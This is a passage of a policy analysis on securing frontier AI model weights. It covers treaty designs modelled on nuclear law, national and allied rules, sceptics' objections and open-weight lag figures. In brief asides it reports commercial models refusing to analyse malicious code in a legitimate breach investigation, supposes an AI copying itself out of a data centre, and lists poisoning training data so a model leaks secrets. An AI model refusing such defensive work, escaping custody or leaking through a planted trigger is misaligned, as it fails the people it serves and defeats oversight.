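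None of the draft's fifteen articles requires states to protect weights from theft. The draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data away from a training site, and it requires the treaty's technical body to "maintain robust security practices", which it does not define. That body could demand copies of any model whose training it monitors, including the finished version, so it would become another target for thieves. An appendix recommends better security for AI projects to keep models from terrorists and rogue states.

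Even a treaty that stops the training of larger models leaves a gap if it does not require developers to protect weights. Developers could keep running their existing models, some of which were trained with far more computing power than the new limit allows. Anyone outside the treaty who stole one of these models could start from a capability that the parties had agreed not to build again.

### A separate treaty or one clause among many

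A treaty could require states only to protect the weights of their models, leaving them free to develop any models they like. Or the duty to protect weights could be one clause in a treaty that also limits development. The worries about harm abroad and careless competitors support either version, but the monitoring argument supports only the second, because the first has no development limits to monitor.

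A separate treaty on protecting weights would require less of governments than one that also limits AI. A government that rejects any limit on AI could still join, and the treaty could survive if talks on limits collapsed. Nuclear law provides a precedent, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the spread of weapons and the nuclear material convention deals with theft and sabotage. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft.

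A clause on protecting weights in a larger treaty could use the same inspectors and chip records as the treaty's limits on AI development. But it could conflict with how those limits are enforced. The MIRI draft allows a state, as a last resort, to sabotage AI development that breaks the agreement, including through cyberattacks, and asks other parties not to retaliate. A duty to prevent and punish sabotage would need an exception for such attacks, and governments would disagree about when the exception applied.

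In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour a third design, a framework convention on AI. States would first agree on broad aims and general duties, then add specific agreements called protocols, one of which could cover weight security. This would link weight security to other AI rules without delaying it until all of them were agreed, though states would have to conclude the framework first.

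### The nuclear material convention rewritten for weights

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980) is the closest model for a separate treaty. The table shows its main articles, as amended in 2005, rewritten for weights.

| Article | Rule for nuclear material | Version for weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: scope | Covers civilian material and facilities, but not military ones | Covers closed frontier weights in civilian hands and the data centres that hold them | Partly |
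| 2A: duty to protect | Each state maintains a regime against theft and sabotage, with laws and a regulator | Each state licenses and inspects developers and cloud hosts | Mostly |
| 3–4: transfers | No export without assurances of protection on the journey | No transfer abroad without assurances of protection on the way and on arrival | Partly |
| 5: recovery | States warn one another, help find stolen material and return it | States warn one another, trace copies and delete those they find | Warnings do, return does not |
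| 6: confidentiality | No state must reveal information that would endanger security | The same | Yes |
| 7: offences | States punish theft, embezzlement, smuggling, sabotage and threats | States punish unauthorised copying, transfer, alteration and destruction | Partly |
| 8–11B: suspects | States prosecute suspects or extradite them | The same | For criminals, rarely for state agents |
| 16: review | One conference after five years; later ones at least five years apart | A conference every year | Only with the shorter interval |

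The duty to protect is the easiest part to reuse. Article 2A leaves responsibility with each state but requires it to have a regulator and to apply twelve principles. Several of these correspond closely to good practice for weights: the state assesses the current threat, sets stricter rules for more dangerous material, requires several layers of defence and makes the licence holder primarily responsible. The article also lets a state exempt material that it reasonably decides needs no such protection. For weights, that could cover models that open-weight models have overtaken, much like the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. One principle, under which responsibility for a nuclear shipment passes from one state to another, would need changing. A developer that sends weights abroad usually keeps a copy, so both states would have to remain responsible.

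Deciding which models a treaty should cover is harder. The convention defines nuclear material by its isotopes, which don't change from year to year. AI models are usually measured by the number of training operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A treaty could instead cover models that show dangerous capabilities in certain tests, but governments would then have to agree on the tests.

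The military exemption causes another problem because identical copies of a model can serve a company's customers and an army at the same time, whereas a batch of plutonium can't be in a civilian store and a weapon at once. If the exemption covered every copy of a model, a government could remove the model from the treaty by giving the army a copy. If it covered only the army's copy, someone could steal the same weights from the army, where the treaty wouldn't apply.

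The comparison fails most clearly on recovery. When police return stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it. When they return a stolen copy of a model, the developer gains nothing because it still has the original, and no one can prove that the thief kept no other copies. The parts of Article 5 that are useful for weights are its duties to warn other states quickly and to help them. A version for weights could also require each party to remove stolen copies from servers in its territory and to refuse the thief computing power there. This would slow the model's spread but would not undo the theft.

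The list of offences would need new definitions. In many legal systems theft means depriving the owner of something, which copying weights does not do. The convention also punishes anyone who unlawfully possesses or uses nuclear material, but only if this causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. A spy agency's secret use of a stolen model might never meet that test, just as it might never trigger California's reporting duty. And if an AI system copies itself out of a data centre, there may be no person who intended the crime.

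The nuclear convention requires a state either to extradite a suspect or to submit the case to its prosecutors. The same rule in a treaty on weights would help against criminal groups but, like the cybercrime conventions, would do little about spies acting for a state. The nuclear convention also excludes the official activities of military forces to the extent that other international rules govern them. A treaty on weights with the same clause could leave out some of the most capable attackers, including military hacking units.

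Finally, five years is too long between reviews. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at one conference would take about 4 × 10^23 at the next, five years later. Scher and colleagues chose reviews every three years for their own draft and accept that even this may be too slow.

### The risk of a weak minimum

Critics object that governments would agree only to what the least willing of them could accept, and that companies would then treat this minimum as sufficient. The nuclear convention partly supports this objection. Its parties must apply the twelve principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and its 2005 amendment did not take effect until 2016.

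Supporters can reply that a minimum still leaves each state free to demand more, and that outside the EU hardly any developer now faces a binding minimum. Belfield notes that the first inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency later gained much wider powers. His example also shows that such expansion can be slow, since the agency's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

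Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that sets specific duties from the start wherever states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols. The treaty on trade in hazardous waste took this approach, regulating shipments in detail and leaving liability for later. For weights, the immediate duties might be to track and encrypt every copy, vet staff with access and report thefts. These duties would make the general promise in the Seoul pledge more precise.

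The treaty could also leave technical details to a body that can change them quickly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change certain limits immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A weights treaty could use the same procedure for security controls, so that the response to a newly discovered attack wouldn't have to wait for an amendment. But either the United States or China could veto the change. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it stops governments from loosening the rules under short-term pressure, but it would also let one government block stricter rules.

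Whether a weak minimum standard is enough depends on the treaty's purpose. A standard that stopped criminal groups, roughly SL3, would prevent many of the thefts most likely to hurt people in other countries, even if the strongest intelligence services could still steal weights. It would not be enough for monitoring compliance with limits on AI, because a government that wanted a secret copy could order its own developer to make one.

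## The case for national rules and agreements among allies first

A treaty on weights would probably take years to negotiate, and it would still bind companies only through national law. Supporters of a national approach would therefore start with national law. Most of the leading closed models belong to a handful of American companies, so one government could require protection for most of the weights worth stealing. Agreements with the countries that host those companies' data centres could cover many of the copies held abroad.

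Having so few companies to supervise also helps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of ways to make American developers improve their security, points out that a regulator could deal with each frontier developer directly and tailor its oversight. By contrast, America's health-privacy rules apply to more than a million organisations, too many for regulators to inspect routinely.

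National law can still be slow. In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made such standards enforceable only in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Congress has not yet passed any security law for frontier AI, so national rules will come sooner than a treaty only if legislators or officials choose to act.

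### What a security regime needs

Mitch and colleagues compared eight American security regimes (they count seven but list eight), covering chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other defence contracts, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom currently worked for AI developers. They concluded that a regime needs four elements: a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

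Several regimes had the legal powers they needed but too few people to use them. The number of investigators enforcing the health-privacy rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved services. A regulator for model weights would oversee far fewer companies but would have to compete with them for specialists.

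Security requirements can prescribe particular measures, such as a type of encryption, or set an outcome and let the company decide how to achieve it. Prescribed measures are easier to check, but companies may treat them as a checklist. Outcomes suit companies with different systems and leave room for new defences, but an inspector has to judge whether a company has done enough. The payment-card standard combines the two by letting companies replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as the EU's Code of Practice does for weights.

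Verification can also create false confidence. When researchers tested the scanners that check companies against the payment-card standard, some missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates. Enforcement depends on fines, publicity, or withdrawing a licence or contract. Regulators usually give a company time to fix the problem before imposing a penalty.

In comparing the regimes, Mitch and colleagues could identify what helps companies comply, but they could not establish which regime best prevents theft because there is little public information on how secure the regulated companies actually are.

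### Chemical plants and defence contractors

The chemical regime looked well designed. It applied only to sites holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals and set 18 security outcomes for them to meet, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which the Department of Homeland Security reviewed. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site, so the danger to outsiders was clear.

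A government review in 2020 found that the department had not updated the regime's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some sites no longer considered it relevant. The regime's legal authority expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce it. A law on weights could also become outdated or expire, and it would become outdated sooner because both AI models and the tools for attacking them change within months.

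The Defense Department's contracts required suppliers to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information they held, but the department at first made the mistake of trusting suppliers to assess their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that some did not require multifactor authentication and some were poor at finding and fixing known security flaws. The department responded with a scheme requiring many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract, but it did not publish the scheme's final rule until October 2024.

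California's law for frontier developers relies on each company's own account of its security, and the EU's Code calls for regular outside reviews only where a company lacks expertise. The defence audit suggests that both should require independent checks from the start. Some small firms have avoided defence work because of the security rules, but the cost of checks matters less for frontier developers, which are mostly large and well funded.

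### Four models for frontier developers

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to improve developers' security and rate each on three points. The ratings are their own judgements, informed by the case studies and interviews.

| Model | How it would bind developers | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An act of Congress covering all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
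| Authorisation for federal use | A condition of selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Rules of a consortium that developers choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | No obligation | Low | Low | Low |

The first model is closest to what a treaty would require of each state. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would place developers in tiers by the computing power they used for training. Those above 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses, would have to defend against foreign states. They would submit security plans, admit inspectors, let government hackers test their defences, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. The regulator could also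 halt the training or release of a model.

Even this model would not necessarily stop the strongest attackers, because its requirements roughly correspond to SL3 and SL4, not SL5. Its "high" rating for security is therefore relative to the other three models. The tiers would also need regular revision as training becomes more efficient.

Industry certification would give developers standards that suit their systems, but an industry body would struggle to punish members that broke the rules. The power industry's standards body had the same problem until Congress gave it legal authority. Voluntary collaboration could help in narrower ways. For example, intelligence agencies could share warnings about spies, or the government could help companies vet staff. These measures would be useful under any of the other approaches and could start before a law passed.

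Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules might slow American developers while foreign competitors avoid similar costs. Advocates of national rules therefore need some way to extend them to other countries.

### How national rules reach other countries

A government can set security conditions for anything it buys. Under the second RAND model, a clause in federal contracts would require every AI system that agencies buy to meet a security standard, wherever its developer is based. Allied governments could put the same clause in their own contracts. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up government customers, so it works best on companies that want those contracts.

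The clause would also have to cover the systems on which developers build their models. Federal agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services. As Mitch and colleagues note, this lets developers serve the government without applying all the required controls to their development systems. A thief could steal the same weights from those systems instead of from the better-protected government copy.

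Export licences offer more leverage, because the exporting government can refuse to let the product leave. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department never enforced, used this power to attach security conditions to weights sent abroad. The rule applied to controlled weights worldwide, so a foreign company holding them would have needed American permission to pass them on (described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

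Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule from the department, effective 19 November 2026, removed from the export regulations both the control on weights and a scheme for approving foreign data centres that met security and other conditions. A single agency could create a worldwide rule on weights without waiting for Congress or any foreign government, but a new administration could cancel it just as easily.

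The November rule shows how far conditions on data centres can reach. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre supplies companies based in China or certain other countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its checks on customers, officials will presume that the exporter knew. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve such customers.

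These conditions govern who uses the chips and don't address how well the data centre protects any weights it holds. But a government that can require a foreign data centre to check its customers could also require it to encrypt weights and admit auditors. The United Arab Emirates already accepts a similar arrangement for chips. Under a July 2026 rule, only approved organisations there can receive advanced chips without a licence, and American officials consider a commercial applicant's ability to comply and past record (Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*). American officials could add a standard for weights to that approval without creating a new institution.

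Such conditions can even apply to buyers in China. US licensing rules in the Federal Register for certain chip exports to China require the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions work only as long as buyers want American chips enough to accept them.

Mutual recognition would spread a standard without that kind of pressure. If Britain and Japan each accepted the other's security certificates, a developer audited in one country could store weights in the other without a second full audit. Governments already do this for ordinary technology products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security, but they generally recognise one another's certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny. A similar agreement for weights might therefore cover protection against criminals, while governments insisted on checking protection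 against spies themselves. No government appears to have made such an agreement.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, the most recent agreement among American partners. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI.

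The declaration is not binding on its face. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, the governments "declare our common understanding" and affirm that protecting certain technologies is a "shared endeavor". They accept no specific duties, inspections or penalties, and the text has no provision for ratification or entry into force.

The declaration also doesn't mention AI models or weights. It covers "sensitive technologies", including software and knowledge, whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Stolen frontier weights could give such an advantage. But the definition also refers to technologies "essential to SI supply chains" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI), and weights are arguably a product of such a supply chain, not an input to it. A second category,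 critical infrastructure, covers disruption and hostile control, so it could include sabotage of a data centre.

The follow-up work could still produce a standard for weights. The State Department lists five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. Israel's reading of the agreement is encouraging because Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of sensitive technological knowledge as a central objective.

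Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, has said the initiative met a need for something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The declaration came less than a year after the launch, which is fast for diplomacy, but the governments agreed to very little. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed forum of its kind. By the time he wrote, it had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, so most members did not sign in San Francisco. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, but there appears to have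 been no public confirmation by early December.

Allies also have reason to worry about depending on the United States. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026) calls the EU's membership a form of vassalage. The description is hostile, but the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else. Allied governments may accept American security conditions more readily if they get reliable access to the models in return.

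### Leaving China out

Critics of an allied approach object that it excludes the main rival and could worsen the rivalry. After the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry said it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", as paraphrased in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). American officials have given China grounds for suspicion. At the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of an AI race that requires "a comprehensive victory". The State Department says the initiative isn't meant to isolate any country, and the signing did not stop American and Chinese leaders from discussing AI later that month.

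If American and allied data centres become harder to break into, fewer thefts of model weights will succeed, whether or not China joins an agreement. China's absence also leaves few valuable closed weights unprotected, as long as its leading developers keep publishing the weights of their best models.

Guarding one's own weights is also less threatening to a rival than denying it chips. But Pax Silica and the export rules combine the two, so Beijing may see a security standard as part of an effort to hold China back. Allies could reduce that suspicion by keeping the standard separate from chip controls and letting any country adopt it. Some suspicion would remain, because better security would help American companies keep their lead, and a rival that could no longer steal their models might have more reason to sabotage them.

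## The case that a treaty on weights is the wrong aim

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of national rules disagree about who should set the standard, but both assume that the law should protect weights. Other critics doubt this, arguing that files are too easy to copy for nuclear-style rules to work, that rivals can get similar abilities without the weights, and that strict custody could leave a few companies and governments in control of AI.

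### Why plutonium is a poor comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three ways AI differs from nuclear technology. First, nuclear technology has one use that dominates world politics, while AI has many ordinary uses. Second, a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can obtain, and AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them and Chinese companies may learn to make them. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI models differ by degree in how useful they are. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

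This argument is mainly against trying to stop the spread of AI, which is a more ambitious aim than a duty to guard weights. The nuclear material convention requires a state to protect its own civilian stocks whether or not its neighbours have any. Closed weights are also scarce for a while, since only the developer and its hosts hold copies. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls provide "a window of time" before competitors catch up. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies they prefer as a model, sets security standards. Their criticism is a stronger objection to the larger plans of Belfield and MIRI, which depend on keeping chips scarce.

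Later evidence on chips is less favourable to them. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A developer that short of chips would gain a lot from stealing a finished model, because it could skip the training.

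A more practical problem is that inspectors can't detect copying by counting weight files. At a nuclear plant, they take the material held at the start of a period, add what the plant received, subtract what it shipped and compare the result with what they find. A shortfall warns them of a possible theft. If a spy copies one of twelve registered weight files, inspectors will still count twelve. A register of copies, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, is still useful because it limits the places where a thief can look, but the developer has to catch the theft while the data is leaving. A regime for weights would therefore depend almost entirely on prevention, and it is uncertain whether prevention can work against the strongest states.

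### Unix, cryptography and pirated music

Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, takes his examples from computing instead. He argues that protecting weights will become less important as models improve, and compares it with failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and the copying of music and films. From about 1975 to 1995, AT&T and other vendors gave universities the Unix code under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. Then Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace it. Muffett concedes that RAND's advice would suit a company's strategy document or staff database, but thinks it is useless for something as big as frontier AI, where he expects the winners to be those who publish and keep innovating.

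The three cases differ from closed weights mostly in who held a copy. Universities needed the Unix code for research, and film and music companies sold their products to millions of people, who could each pass on a copy. But an AI developer can serve millions of customers without giving any of them the weights. Cryptography spread because its methods are short enough to print in a book, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models fit Muffett's pattern much better, since both companies had given copies to outsiders.

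His account of Linux is harder to answer. AT&T's secret lost its value because other people wrote a substitute, and better security for the Unix code would not have prevented that.

### Open models a few months behind

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for stolen ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 (*Open-weight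 models*).

Other tests show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the results on private data are probably a better guide to how much a thief would gain by stealing weights.

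For crime, the most important gap between open and closed models is in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

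The lag can be longer on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested an earlier Kimi model, K3, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both results are from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

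Such a lead can disappear quickly, however. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested both models on the same set of browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On that test, guarding Mythos Preview carefully had kept the ability from the public for about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger, but the result is also evidence against the lasting value of its own precautions.

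### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

A rival that wants more than the open models offer can train on a closed model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

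The US government took up the complaint. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The Chinese embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Moonshot says changes to Kimi K3's architecture improved the model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their models' ability comes from distillation, as Transformer notes about Kimi.

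Sceptics see distillation as a way around security for the weights, but it does not produce a copy of the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly helps with post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, the earlier stage, builds the model's basic abilities and takes far more computing power. Stolen weights would give a rival the results of both stages.

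Developers can also make distillation harder. Unnamed people familiar with Z.ai's plans blamed better safeguards for part of the delay to its next flagship model, which the company had meant to release in November 2026. Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became more difficult to use (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The switch supports the sceptics, because it shows how easily a rival moves to the least protected source. If rivals do this, successful measures against distillation would also make the weights a more tempting target, so a country that adopts those measures has more reason to protect the weights.

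### Stolen research methods

Guarding the weights also does not protect a developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their RAND study of "algorithmic insights" to cover this gap in the earlier work on weights. They define an insight as any technique or design knowledge that materially improves an AI system, from a new way to clean training data to a trick for running models cheaply. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Five of the new ones involve people: questioning staff, exploiting former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, watching or listening from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

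Some of the most valuable insights, such as a training method, are small enough for an engineer to explain in conversation, which is impossible with a trillion weights. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some routes to them, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former staff. To protect insights, a company first has to reach a suitable security level for its weights and then add further measures. The study sorts those measures into five insight security levels (ISLs), which match RAND's five classes of attacker.

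| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests; intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunist | Sharing sensitive research only with those who need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
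| ISL4 | State service, standard operation | Separate encryption for each compartment; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships |
| ISL5 | State service, top-priority operation | Nobody works in two top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

These measures restrict researchers more than guarding a file does. Good AI research often combines ideas from several teams, and compartments prevent that. The experts mostly agreed that ISL4 and ISL5 would be very disruptive but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it. A treaty that imposed such rules on a whole industry would be far harder to accept than one on weights. A treaty that left them out would protect the finished model but not the knowledge needed to make the next one.

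But stolen insights, such as a training method, are little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A criminal group has none of these, while it could use a stolen model the same day. The sceptics' point about research methods therefore applies mainly to rival states and large competitors. Under RAND's study, a company can also choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights. That would be a reasonable choice for a government mostly worried about crime.

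### Who would control the models

If custody did work, some critics would like it even less, because the most capable models would stay with the few companies and countries able to guard them. Relying on intelligence agencies for protection would tie those companies more closely to the state. High fixed costs would also favour large developers. A company that spends billions on computing power can afford a security programme that costs $50 million a year, but that expense would keep a university or a small firm from training a model covered by the rules.

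*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers the problem from the perspective of countries that can't train frontier models. It cites a count that found only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the processors AI needs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Other countries can download an open model and adapt it to their own language and laws without sending data abroad. Gomes expects that if governments restrict such models and offer no alternative, people will turn to unsupervised tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor what they do.

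Researchers have similar worries. AISI does some of its own safety research on open models and counts the ability to do such research among the benefits of those models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks struggle to get special access to closed models. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company used a Chinese open model instead.

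None of these critics objects to a duty to guard closed weights as such. Gomes opposes restrictions on open models, but he wants an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's, an analogy Horowitz and Kahn reject. His alternative is to build safeguards into the chips that run AI, including hardware protection for weights. A duty limited to closed weights would leave open models available. Outside researchers rarely hold closed weights today, so they would lose little, and a treaty could let them work with the weights inside a secure facility.

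The more serious worry is that governments would go on to restrict open models. A government that makes one company spend heavily to keep a model from criminals will question why another may publish an equally capable one. A developer could also avoid the cost of security by publishing its weights, which would give officials a further reason to restrict publication. Such restrictions are plausible. In late July 2026 the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies, eventually including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions on open models (@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*).

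Negotiators could add a clause stating that the treaty doesn't restrict publication. This would reassure the critics, at least until a government passed its own law restricting it, and would probably make Chinese participation easier. But any capability the treaty protects may still be free to download within months, so supporters have to show that a delay of a few months justifies the treaty.

### What a delay is worth

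Suppose a standard would delay a theft by D months, and the thief could get an equally capable model in some other way after L months. The useful delay, U, is the smaller of the two, because stopping a theft achieves little once the thief can download an equal model. Let q be the yearly chance of a theft that the standard would delay, and h the extra harm the thief would do in each month of early access. The standard then prevents an expected harm of q × U × h a year. If it costs C a year, it pays for itself when

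h > C ÷ (q × U).

The table uses the figures from the earlier example of cross-border harm: a cost of $50 million a year and a five-percentage-point cut in the yearly chance of theft.

| Useful delay | Monthly harm at which the standard pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $1 billion |
| 3 months | $333 million |
| 6 months | $167 million |
| 12 months | $83 million |

If Raschka's three-month lag is right, a stolen model would have to cause about $333 million of extra harm a month to justify the expense. With a 20 per cent chance of theft, the figure falls to $83 million. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of theft or the harm that would follow. But the sceptics are right that a shorter lag raises the monthly harm needed to justify the same spending.

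The public lag probably understates L for the models most worth stealing, because developers may have private models well ahead of the ones they sell. If a thief takes a model three months before its release, and an open model of equal capability appears three months after the release, the public lag is three months but the thief has gained six.

The first months may also matter most. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. If those repairs halve the monthly harm every two months, a three-month delay prevents about 65 per cent of the harm the stolen model could do, and a six-month delay about 88 per cent. Defenders have to use that time to get the fixes to users as well as write them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published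 but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A three-month delay would help much less against biological weapons, where a new vaccine or better detection system can take years.

Other policies change L too. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If limits on that access stretched the open-weight lag from three months to nine, the harm needed in the first example would fall from $333 million a month to $111 million. A careless competitor with an equally good model shortens L, because a thief who fails elsewhere can turn to that competitor within weeks.

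In a race between states, the drawback of security rules that matters is delay. If the rules slow a developer's research by 5 per cent, it loses 0.6 months of progress over a year. If that developer is six months ahead of its rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the rules must cut the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points to protect more of the lead than they use up. Rules that slow research by only 1 per cent must cut it by more than two points. Tracking copies of the weights, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave would probably meet the two-point threshold. Isolating a whole laboratory from the outside world might not meet the ten-point threshold unless the risk of state theft is high.

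## Whether a standard can be written and met against state attackers

Slowing research to protect weights makes sense only if the protection works. Engineers have written detailed standards for two of RAND's five security levels, SL3, which is meant to defend against criminal groups and insiders, and SL5, which is meant to defend against the strongest states. Leading companies have nearly met SL3, but parts of SL5 depend on chips that don't exist yet and on solving open research problems.

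### The two standards

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls. A control is a single security requirement, such as encrypting a file or recording who opens it. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, the American standards agency NIST's catalogue, which many organisations already follow. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company should be able to phase in the controls over six to twelve months.

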